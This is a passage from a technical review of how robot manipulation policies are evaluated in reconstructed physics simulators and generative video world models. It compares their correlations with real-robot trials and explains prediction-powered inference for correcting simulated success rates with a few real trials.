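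The patches aren't solid, so the software also extracts a mesh, a surface of small triangles that the engine uses for collisions. The robot's patches move with the joints of its simulated arm. A generative model called TRELLIS makes a mesh of each object from a few photographs and fills in the sides they don't show. The user then arranges the scene and writes a rule for success, and can also enter the objects' masses. A new scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of human work and less than an hour in total.

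Errors can enter at most of these steps. Glossy tabletops, blank walls and glass panels give the software few features to match between frames. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *ReVeal* that standard methods can leave such surfaces rough or incomplete. Objects cause subtler errors. Engines often build an object's collision shape from convex blocks, which have no hollows, so a bowl or mug can end up filled in. The user can also get the scale wrong. An 8-centimetre-wide mug made 10% too large no longer fits in a gripper that opens to 8.5 centimetres.

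Physical values are the hardest to get from a video. According to *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026), the engine behind PolaRiS gives an object the density of water and a friction coefficient of 0.5 unless the user enters other values. For example, a real mug 8 centimetres wide and 10 tall might weigh 300 grams and have a friction coefficient of 0.3. The simulated mug, which is filled in, would weigh about 500 grams. If two fingers each press with 5 newtons, friction can support 3 newtons in reality and 5 in the simulator. The mug weighs 2.9 newtons in reality and 4.9 in the simulator, so the grasp holds in both, but only because the two errors cancel. Correcting the friction alone would make the simulated robot drop the mug.

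*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates nearly all of the work. The system finds the objects in a single video, builds and positions a mesh for each, and has a vision-language model estimate the mass and friction. This takes about five minutes per object. Another three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised the reconstruction's F1 score from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99, where 1 is perfect. The score measures geometry, so an error in the estimated mass wouldn't lower it.

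### From SIMPLER to soft objects

SIMPLER, the 2024 system that introduced MMRV, used a simpler method, drawing a simulated arm and objects over a photograph of the real background. The photograph can't change with the viewpoint, so the method doesn't work for policies that use a wrist camera, as most general-purpose ones now do. Its developers also named the two sources of error that later studies try to reduce: the visual gap between rendered and real images, and the control gap, where the simulated arm responds differently from the real one to the same command.

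Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, recalculated a correlation of 0.94 between SIMPLER's early results and real trials, using published results for six policies on four tasks with a Google robot. The correlation was only 0.45 against real trials from AutoEval, which also covered six policies and four tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) automatically builds scenes from existing robot videos and compares policies across hundreds of these scenes, using more than 8,500 human preference judgments. Jain and colleagues point out that it keeps the pasted background and therefore the restriction on wrist cameras.

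Soft objects need a different physical model. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) represent each soft object as many small masses joined by springs. They film a person handling the object, then adjust the springs until the simulated object moves as it does in the video. They also correct the splat's colours, because the phone that scanned the scene records colour differently from the robot's cameras.

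They tested four kinds of policy, all trained only on real data, and included intermediate checkpoints. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.94 for packing a plush toy, 0.90 for threading a rope through a clip and 0.92 for pushing a rigid T-shaped block. With NVIDIA's general-purpose simulator Isaac Lab, the correlation was 0.24 for the rope, which they had to model as a chain of rigid links, and 0.65 for the block. Isaac Lab couldn't simulate the toy stably. How much each correction mattered depended on the task. Without the colour correction, the correlation for the block fell to 0.53, and without the fitted springs, the correlation for the toy fell to 0.69.

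These results weaken Mei and colleagues' case for using video models with deformable objects. A simulator can evidently handle some of these objects once someone has fitted a model to each, which is practical for one rope but less so for a basket of mixed laundry.

*DREAM* (2026) uses reconstructed scenes to produce training data, but first checks whether the scenes rank policies correctly. The table includes its results with those of the other recent systems.

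| System | Policies and tasks | Agreement with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues | 4 VLAs in 6 scenes | Mean r 0.90; lowest 0.81 |
| Soft-body simulator, Zhang and colleagues | 4 kinds of policy, with checkpoints, on 3 tasks | r from 0.90 to 0.94; MMRV 0.08 to 0.17 |
| SimFoundry, Ranawaka and colleagues | 5 policies on 4 tasks, and 3 policies on 3 harder ones | Mean r 0.91; MMRV 0.02 |
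| *DREAM* | 3 policies on 2 tasks | r 0.98 and 0.99; MMRV 0 |

The success rates themselves can still be wrong. DREAM's were too low, and video models' scores were too low in some studies and too high in others.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes broader claims for the technology of SceniX, a simulation company that joined World Labs in July 2026. World Labs says the simulations predict both the relative performance of policies and the conditions in which they fail. In one demonstration, a simulated robot and a real one pack a box using the same recorded actions, and the results match closely. This is good evidence about the physics of that box, but replaying recorded actions doesn't test a policy's decisions. Some of the researchers behind the soft-body simulator worked at SceniX, and their study is more informative because it compares success rates in closed loop.

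### How faithful the scene has to be

Most of these studies build one copy of each workspace, so they can't show how much the quality of the copy matters. Verma and colleagues built two copies of a two-armed robot's workspace from the same photographs and video. The first followed a recipe like PolaRiS's, with default physics and object sizes judged by eye. The second used a measured scale, collision shapes that kept bowls and mugs hollow, and estimated masses and friction. They ran two policies on five tasks in each copy, with 20 trials for each pairing of policy and task. An outside company ran and graded the matching real trials.

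| | Default version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the score (percentage points) | 17.5 | 7.0 |
| Correlation with real scores | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Disagreement about where trials stopped (percentage points) | 48.5 | 42.0 |

Only the difference in score error is clearly larger than chance would produce. The effect was large in the latte cup task, where the π0.5 policy had to move the cup onto a cutting board. The policy averaged 3.65 points out of 10 on the real robot, 3.75 in the improved version and 0.25 in the default one.

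The researchers work for Kaedim, the company whose tools produced the improved version. They also built the default version, using one photograph per object while PolaRiS uses several, so the gap may be smaller for PolaRiS itself. The improved version changed shape, scale, physics and background together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them a developer should fix first.

Even the improved version often got the point of failure wrong. Some of the 42-point disagreement is sampling noise, since two sets of 20 trials spread evenly over five stages would differ by about 25 points through chance alone. But a physics scene that gives accurate scores doesn't necessarily show correctly how a policy fails.

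ReVeal isolates the effect of the background. Wang and colleagues kept the objects and robot the same, rebuilt the surroundings with three methods, and ran three policies on eight humanoid tasks. The more faithful the method, the more closely the simulated results agreed with the real ones. Three methods would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six, so this is only moderate evidence.

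Ranking policies in general may not require an exact copy of a real scene. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* notes that reconstructing a scene can take more than an hour. The company's RoboLab benchmark instead assembles scenes from a library of 3D objects in minutes. Across its 120 tasks, *RoboLab* ranked four policies in the same order as the real-robot benchmark RoboArena. The correlation was only 0.68, but it compares success rates with RoboArena's chess-style Elo ratings, and the two need not be linearly related. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), another large simulation benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.96 with the results of 752 RoboArena picking tasks. Such benchmarks can help a developer choose a general-purpose policy, but they don't measure how well it works in a particular kitchen.

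### Both methods on the same policies and tasks

The best evidence for choosing between the methods comes from Jain and colleagues, who ran their four VLAs on the same tasks in PolaRiS and in the video model Ctrl-World, then compared the scores with 20 real trials per policy in each scene. PolaRiS ranked the policies accurately. Ctrl-World misranked them, with an MMRV of 0.22, and often hallucinated badly when the robot touched objects, which made the videos hard to score. People scored the generated videos, so a poor automatic judge can't explain the misranking.

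This result clearly favors reconstruction, but Jain and colleagues first fine-tuned every policy on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes, so that PolaRiS's simulated images would differ less from the policies' training data. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Ranawaka and colleagues later ran PolaRiS on their own tasks without fine-tuning, and its correlation was more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's.

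The fine-tuning takes less than 25 minutes, but it requires access to the policy's weights. It also changes the policy, so the developer must either deploy the fine-tuned copy or accept that the score was measured on a slightly different policy.

Jain and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the simulated images. When they ran one policy with real images and simulated motion, its performance didn't drop. With simulated images and real motion, performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. A video model has an advantage here because each trial starts from real photographs.

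The comparison also covers only one video model, from 2025. PolaRiS had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena scores, but the newer RoboWorld did about as well with more policies and without fine-tuning them on simulated images. PolaRiS used its own six scenes, so these results can't show which evaluator is better.

### Why correlations from separate studies don't settle it

Ctrl-World's results show how much a correlation depends on the test. In *BWM* (2026), Ctrl-World has a correlation of 0.986 with the RoboTwin simulator across five versions of π0.5 that deliberately differ in ability. Its average correlation within single tasks is far lower in WorldFailBench, which uses the same simulator.

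A single weak policy can have a similar effect. *AnyRank* (2026) used Ctrl-World to score seven RoboArena policies in 40 scenes. The scores correlated strongly with real performance when the set included one particularly poor policy, but they were little help in ordering the other six. Twenty real trials per policy didn't separate those six well either, so they may have been very similar. *AnyRank* concludes that existing simulators and video models both predict performance only weakly over large, varied sets of starting conditions.

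Viola expresses agreement as the success rate a developer would lose by trusting the evaluator. In SIMPLER's own comparison, choosing the top-scoring policy for each task loses an average of 1.7 percentage points compared with the best possible choices. That small loss did not carry over to the comparison with AutoEval's real trials, where the same procedure loses 41.5 points, more than the 25.5 points lost by using the best overall policy for every task.

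Viola also calculates the largest loss that a reported correlation allows. None of the 51 correlations in eleven robot papers guarantees a loss below five points, and even the highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points. These are worst cases, and real evaluators usually do much better. Still, the difference between correlations of 0.91 and 0.98 is a poor reason to choose one method over the other. A fairer test would repeat the comparison by Jain and colleagues with a current video model and policies not fine-tuned on simulated images.

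### Wrong parameters and plausible inventions

The two methods also differ in what they demand from a developer and in how they fail.

| | Reconstructed physics scene | Generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual match | Small differences from the first frame, but the scene stays stable | Starts from real photographs, then drifts |
| Contact | Computed from shape, mass and friction, any of which may be wrong | Learned from recordings; grip and slip are weak points |
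| Soft objects | Works for a few objects after fitting each one | Needs recordings of similar objects, but no separate model of each |
| Liquids | Not part of the tests above | Volume and level can change impossibly |
| New objects | Each needs a mesh, a scale and physical values | A photograph is enough to start, but the object may move like a more familiar one |
| Set-up | Up to an hour or so per scene | Little per scene, but training the model takes days and often needs data from the robot |
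| Running cost | 5 to 30 frames per second on one GPU for the soft-body simulator | About 86 seconds of H100 time per 30-second trial for Jeon and colleagues, including the policy |
| Object positions | Known exactly, so code can check success | A person or model has to judge them from the images |

The work of setting up a scene favours video when a developer wants a few trials in each of many rooms, and reconstruction when the developer will run thousands of trials in the same workspace. Reconstruction also gives access to object positions, which removes most of the judge's error in scoring trials. Verma and colleagues checked 30 simulated trials by eye and agreed with the automatic score on 28.

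Physics scenes are easier to repeat because the developer can put every object back in exactly the same place, but the scores still vary. In the default version of Verma and colleagues' workspace, two batches of 20 table-clearing trials with the same settings averaged 38.65 and 47.00 points out of 70. Each trial shifted the objects by up to a centimetre, which can be enough to change what a policy does.

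The most important difference is the kind of error each produces. A physics scene goes wrong when a mass, shape or camera position is wrong, and a developer can look up each of these values. If nobody knows a mug's friction, the developer can run every policy with friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the policies rank the same each time, the developer can choose between them without measuring the friction.

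A video model has no friction value that a developer can look up or change. When it hasn't learned what would happen in a situation, it generates a plausible but made-up outcome. Retraining on recordings of failures can remove some of these errors, but the developer has no direct way to find the rest.

But someone has to look for errors in a physics scene, and finding them doesn't guarantee a fix. Verma and colleagues discovered that six complete sets of runs had used the wrong camera height, an error they couldn't have detected from the scores alone. With the MolmoAct2 policy, the real robot scored zero in 13 of 20 block-stacking trials, while no simulated trial scored zero in either version of the workspace. Trying different values for finger friction, camera exposure and the arm's controller didn't close the gap. They haven't confirmed the cause, but they suspect that the simulated arm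 responds differently to commands, which would affect both versions equally.

### Learned motion in three dimensions

Some systems combine the two methods, for example by having a simulator handle the physics and a generative model produce the images. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates what a car's sensors would detect while the simulator AlpaSim controls the traffic and physics. For robot arms, the same approach could reduce the visual gap that made PolaRiS depend on fine-tuning, and Jain and colleagues suggest generative rendering as a next step.

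In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues present the 3D World Simulator, in which a network learns how objects move, as in a video model, but predicts a three-dimensional scene. Three fixed cameras and two wrist cameras measure the workspace as a cloud of coloured points. An encoder sorts the points into voxels, small cubes in a fixed grid, and compresses them. A second network predicts the next compressed state from the recent ones and the robot's action. A decoder then turns this state into particles, each a small Gaussian patch, so the system can draw the scene from any camera.

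The network makes predictions for a fixed set of voxels. Many earlier 3D models instead track each particle from one moment to the next, which is difficult when a cloth folds over itself or a hand hides an object. The network doesn't need to predict the robot or the room, because the system draws the arms from their joint positions and uses a scan for the background.

This design avoids some faults of ordinary video models. All the camera views come from one scene, so they can't contradict each other, and the arm keeps its shape. The system runs at more than 50 frames per second on a single RTX 5090 graphics card, partly because it predicts the next state directly instead of removing noise in several steps. Direct prediction may be less suitable when an action could have two quite different results, such as a rope catching on a clip or slipping off, because the network outputs only one prediction.

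The motion of the objects is still learned, so a missed grasp could lift a towel if the training data contained too few misses. Wang and colleagues warn that the cloth will look strange if a user moves the arms somewhere the training data didn't cover. The particles also aren't labeled by object, so a program can't check success as easily as in a physics engine.

The published evidence on policy evaluation consists of selected examples. For pushing a T-shaped block, folding a cloth and inserting a plug, the researchers show one trial that succeeds in the model and one that fails. These examples show that the model can depict both outcomes, but not how often the real robot would have had the same result. The researchers give no correlation with real success rates.

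## Correcting the scores with a few real trials

A success rate from a simulator can be too high or too low, and running more simulated trials won't show by how much. A developer can measure the error by also running the policy on the real robot in some of the same scenes. The usual method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023 to combine a few careful measurements with many predictions that are easier to get. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, give the example of galaxy surveys, where people classify a small set of images and a vision model classifies the rest. In robot evaluation, the real trials are the measurements and the simulated trials are the predictions.

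### Adding the average error

Suppose the policy runs in n scenes both on the robot and in the world model. Each scene then has a real outcome Y and a generated outcome F, which are 1 for success and 0 for failure. In N other scenes, the policy runs only in the world model. The estimated success rate is

p̂ = average of F over the N generated-only trials + average of (Y − F) over the n pairs.

For example, a policy might succeed in 66% of 1,000 trials run only in the world model. In 50 paired scenes, it succeeds 32 times in the world model and 29 times on the robot, so its success rate is 6 percentage points lower on the robot. Subtracting 6 points from 66% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

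This estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the model is, because any tendency to show too many successes raises the generated average and lowers the correction by the same amount. The correction also accounts for the judge's mistakes, so the developer doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

An inaccurate model does make the estimate noisier. If the scenes are independent, the variance is

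Var(p̂) = Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n.

Take 50 pairs, 1,000 generated-only trials and a policy that really succeeds 60% of the time. The standard error from the 50 real trials alone is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069. Now suppose that 8% of all trials are false successes and 2% are false failures. The generated success rate is 66%. Y − F is −1 in 8% of pairs, 1 in 2% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

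√(0.66 × 0.34/1,000 + 0.0964/50) = √(0.00022 + 0.00193) = 0.046.

A developer would need about 112 real trials to get this precision without the world model. Generating more video would hardly help, since even an unlimited number of generated trials would lower the standard error only to 0.044.

With 20% false successes and 10% false failures, the variance of Y − F rises to 0.29, higher than the real outcomes' variance of 0.24. The standard error becomes 0.078, so the developer would have done better to ignore the world model.

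### Weighting the generated trials

A weight λ prevents this. The estimate can be rewritten as

p̂ = average of Y + λ × (average of F over the N generated-only trials − average of F over the n pairs).

With λ = 1 this is the original estimator, and with λ = 0 it uses only the real trials. The rewritten form also shows why the method works. If the 50 paired scenes happen to be easy, the policy will probably do better in them than in the other 1,000 inside the world model too, and the formula lowers the real average to compensate. The less reliably the model distinguishes easy scenes from hard ones, the smaller this adjustment should be. The best weight is

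λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(F)],

and the variance is then

Var(p̂) = [Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between Y and F across scenes.

| False successes, false failures | ρ | Standard error with λ = 1 | Best λ | Standard error with best λ | Real trials needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, 2% | 0.79 | 0.046 | 0.78 | 0.044 | 125 |
| 20%, 10% | 0.36 | 0.078 | 0.36 | 0.065 | 57 |

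With the best weight, the less accurate model no longer does harm, but it adds the equivalent of only seven real trials.

This ρ compares a policy's real and generated outcomes scene by scene, whereas most studies of world models report correlations between success rates across policies. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of scenes both on the robot and in the world model, but not in the same scenes. If every policy's two success rates match in this way, the correlation across policies will be perfect, but ρ may be zero. If ρ is zero, generated trials add nothing to the real ones in this formula, even though the uncorrected score is exactly right.

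Developers have to estimate λ from the same few pairs, so the real standard error will be a little larger than the formula gives. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that estimates its variance from a small sample, and they warn that its confidence intervals could miss the true value more often than they should.

### Tests with physics simulators

SureSim, Badithela and colleagues' version of PPI, uses the full correction (λ = 1) and computes confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, provided the scores have known upper and lower limits. They tested it on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and a copy of the setup in the physics simulator ManiSkill3. They used a commercial tool to make a 3D model of each object from one photograph.

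One policy was a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. The scoring included partial credit, such as 0.5 for a grasp. Moving an object by a centimetre can change the outcome of a real trial, so the researchers ran 20 simulated trials around each real starting position and averaged the scores. Averaging raises the correlation without extra work on the robot.

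With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulated objects, the correlation for the diffusion policy was about 0.7, and the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would take to get an interval that narrow from real trials alone. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. Judging by the variances, the saving for the diffusion policy should have been more than 40%. SureSim probably falls short partly because combining real and simulated scores widens the range of possible values that its intervals have to allow for.

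In a third test, the researchers left out π0's hardest starting position. π0's average real score rose to 0.98, which left little variation for the simulator to predict. The correlation fell to −0.05, and simulation gave no benefit.

*Beyond Binary Success* reports a much larger gain in scenes reconstructed from phone scans. It used 20 pairs and 1,000 simulated trials, and repeated the correction with three sets of pairs. For the π0.5 policy, the three estimates from real trials alone were 75%, 55% and 75%, and the corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%. A separate set of 300 real trials gave 65%.

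That improvement looks like luck. The real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, which implies that with 20 pairs the full correction has a standard error of about 12 points, compared with 10 points for real trials alone. The correlation across the 60 pairs was 0.32, so even the best weight would reduce the variance by only about 10%.

The correction also requires many more simulated trials than real ones. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Mahboob and Weng found that SureSim did worse than averaging the real trials when it had 30 pairs and 20 additional simulated trials. They didn't tune its settings extensively, but with those numbers of trials even the best weight gives only 40% of the variance reduction that unlimited simulation would.

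*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for paired trials. It trains a network to predict success from a description of the scene, such as its first photograph, and uses the predictions in place of F. The network can learn from data from other simulators, other robots or earlier policies, because real trials of the current policy correct its errors.

In a driving test, they had 1,000 results for each of five earlier policies but only 200 for the current one, plus 257 scenes in which they hadn't run the full test. The variance fell by 38.4%, so the estimate was as precise as one from about 325 results without the method. They also tested the method on a Franka arm stacking blocks, with 100 real trials and 5,000 simulated trials of a different policy. The variance fell consistently, but they show the size of the reduction only in charts.

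### What is known about video models

None of these studies corrects a video model's scores, and Badithela and colleagues leave that to future work. But some researchers have collected suitable pairs of real and generated trials. *ViTacWorld* generated one trial from the recorded first moment of each of 600 real trials. It compares only the overall success rates, though, and its correlation of 0.863 across 12 combinations of policy and task doesn't give ρ for any one policy. *WALL-SS* (2026) reports an average error of 2.8 percentage points across 600 pairs. Its model ranked 89% of checkpoint pairs correctly but picked the best checkpoint on only four of six tasks.

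The counts of true and false successes in Li and colleagues' RoboTwin replays imply a correlation ρ of roughly 0.67 for Ctrl-World and 0.80 for DreamTrue. With plenty of generated trials, correlations of this size would reduce the number of real trials needed by up to 45% and 64%, respectively. The reductions would probably be smaller in practice, because the estimates pool policies and tasks of different difficulty and come from replayed actions, with a simulator as the reference.

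### Testing 1X's claim

1X gives no derivation or number of trials for its claim that a world model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two checkpoints 90% of the time if they are really 15 points apart. If the model gets 70% of successes and 70% of failures right, the visible gap shrinks to 6 points, so checkpoints that succeed 60% and 45% of the time would score 54% and 48%. With m generated trials of each, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.498/m). The better checkpoint scores higher 90% of the time when the gap is 1.28 standard errors, so

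m = 0.498 × (1.28/0.06)² ≈ 230.

With 50 trials of each, the choice would be right only about 73% of the time. So the claim is plausible if a developer generates a few hundred trials per checkpoint, but 70% accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

The calculation also assumes that the model makes the same kinds of error for both checkpoints. At 70% accuracy, the model gets 30% of outcomes wrong, and these errors can be false successes or false failures. Suppose the weaker checkpoint has 22% false successes and 8% false failures, as shares of all its trials. Its score is then 45 + 22 − 8 = 59%, higher than the better checkpoint's 54%, even though the model is 70% accurate for both. With 230 trials of each, the developer would pick the better checkpoint only about 14% of the time, and more trials would make the wrong choice more likely. 1X's accuracy figures can't rule this out, because they were measured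 over a whole validation set for each task.

Correcting each checkpoint's score with real trials removes the problem but may not be worthwhile for a gap this large, because about 36 real trials of each checkpoint are enough to pick the better one 90% of the time without a world model. PPI is more useful when the gap is small. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes 356 real trials of each policy without PPI. With plenty of generated trials, PPI reduces that to about 130 if ρ is 0.79, but only to about 310 if ρ is 0.36.

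### The same scenes and the same policy

The correction is valid only if the paired scenes are drawn at random from the same kinds of scene as the generated-only ones. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because their additional simulated objects came from a different library. For π0 in the test with moderate correlation, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the additional ones. The corrected estimate would therefore be about 0.78, while the real trials averaged 0.825. If the additional objects are harder, most of that difference is error that the confidence interval doesn't account for.

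With a video model, each additional scene needs its own starting photograph. Running the policy 20 times from each of the 50 paired photographs gives 1,000 generated trials, but these don't show whether the 50 scenes were unusually easy, so they can't make the estimate more precise. Someone has to arrange and photograph new scenes. Luo and colleagues did this 200 times for block stacking, without running the policy. Editing photographs would be quicker, but the results might not represent the scenes the robot will face.

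Developers also have to repeat the correction for each new policy. The line that Li and colleagues fitted to Ctrl-World's scores,

generated rate = 0.919 × real rate + 0.087,

puts a 10% policy about 8 points too high and a 90% policy only 1 point too high. Subtracting the weak policy's error from the strong one's score would make that score worse. In *ViTacWorld*, correcting every score by the average error of 9 points would still leave one of them at least 17 points off. A policy trained inside the world model needs its own real trials even more, because it may have learned to exploit the model's errors. If a developer picks a checkpoint for its high corrected score, new real trials are necessary to avoid the selection effect.

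PPI doesn't help much with rare accidents. If a policy causes an accident in one trial in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that 50 real trials will include none. If the world model never shows accidents either, every pair will agree, and both the corrected accident rate and its estimated standard error will be zero.
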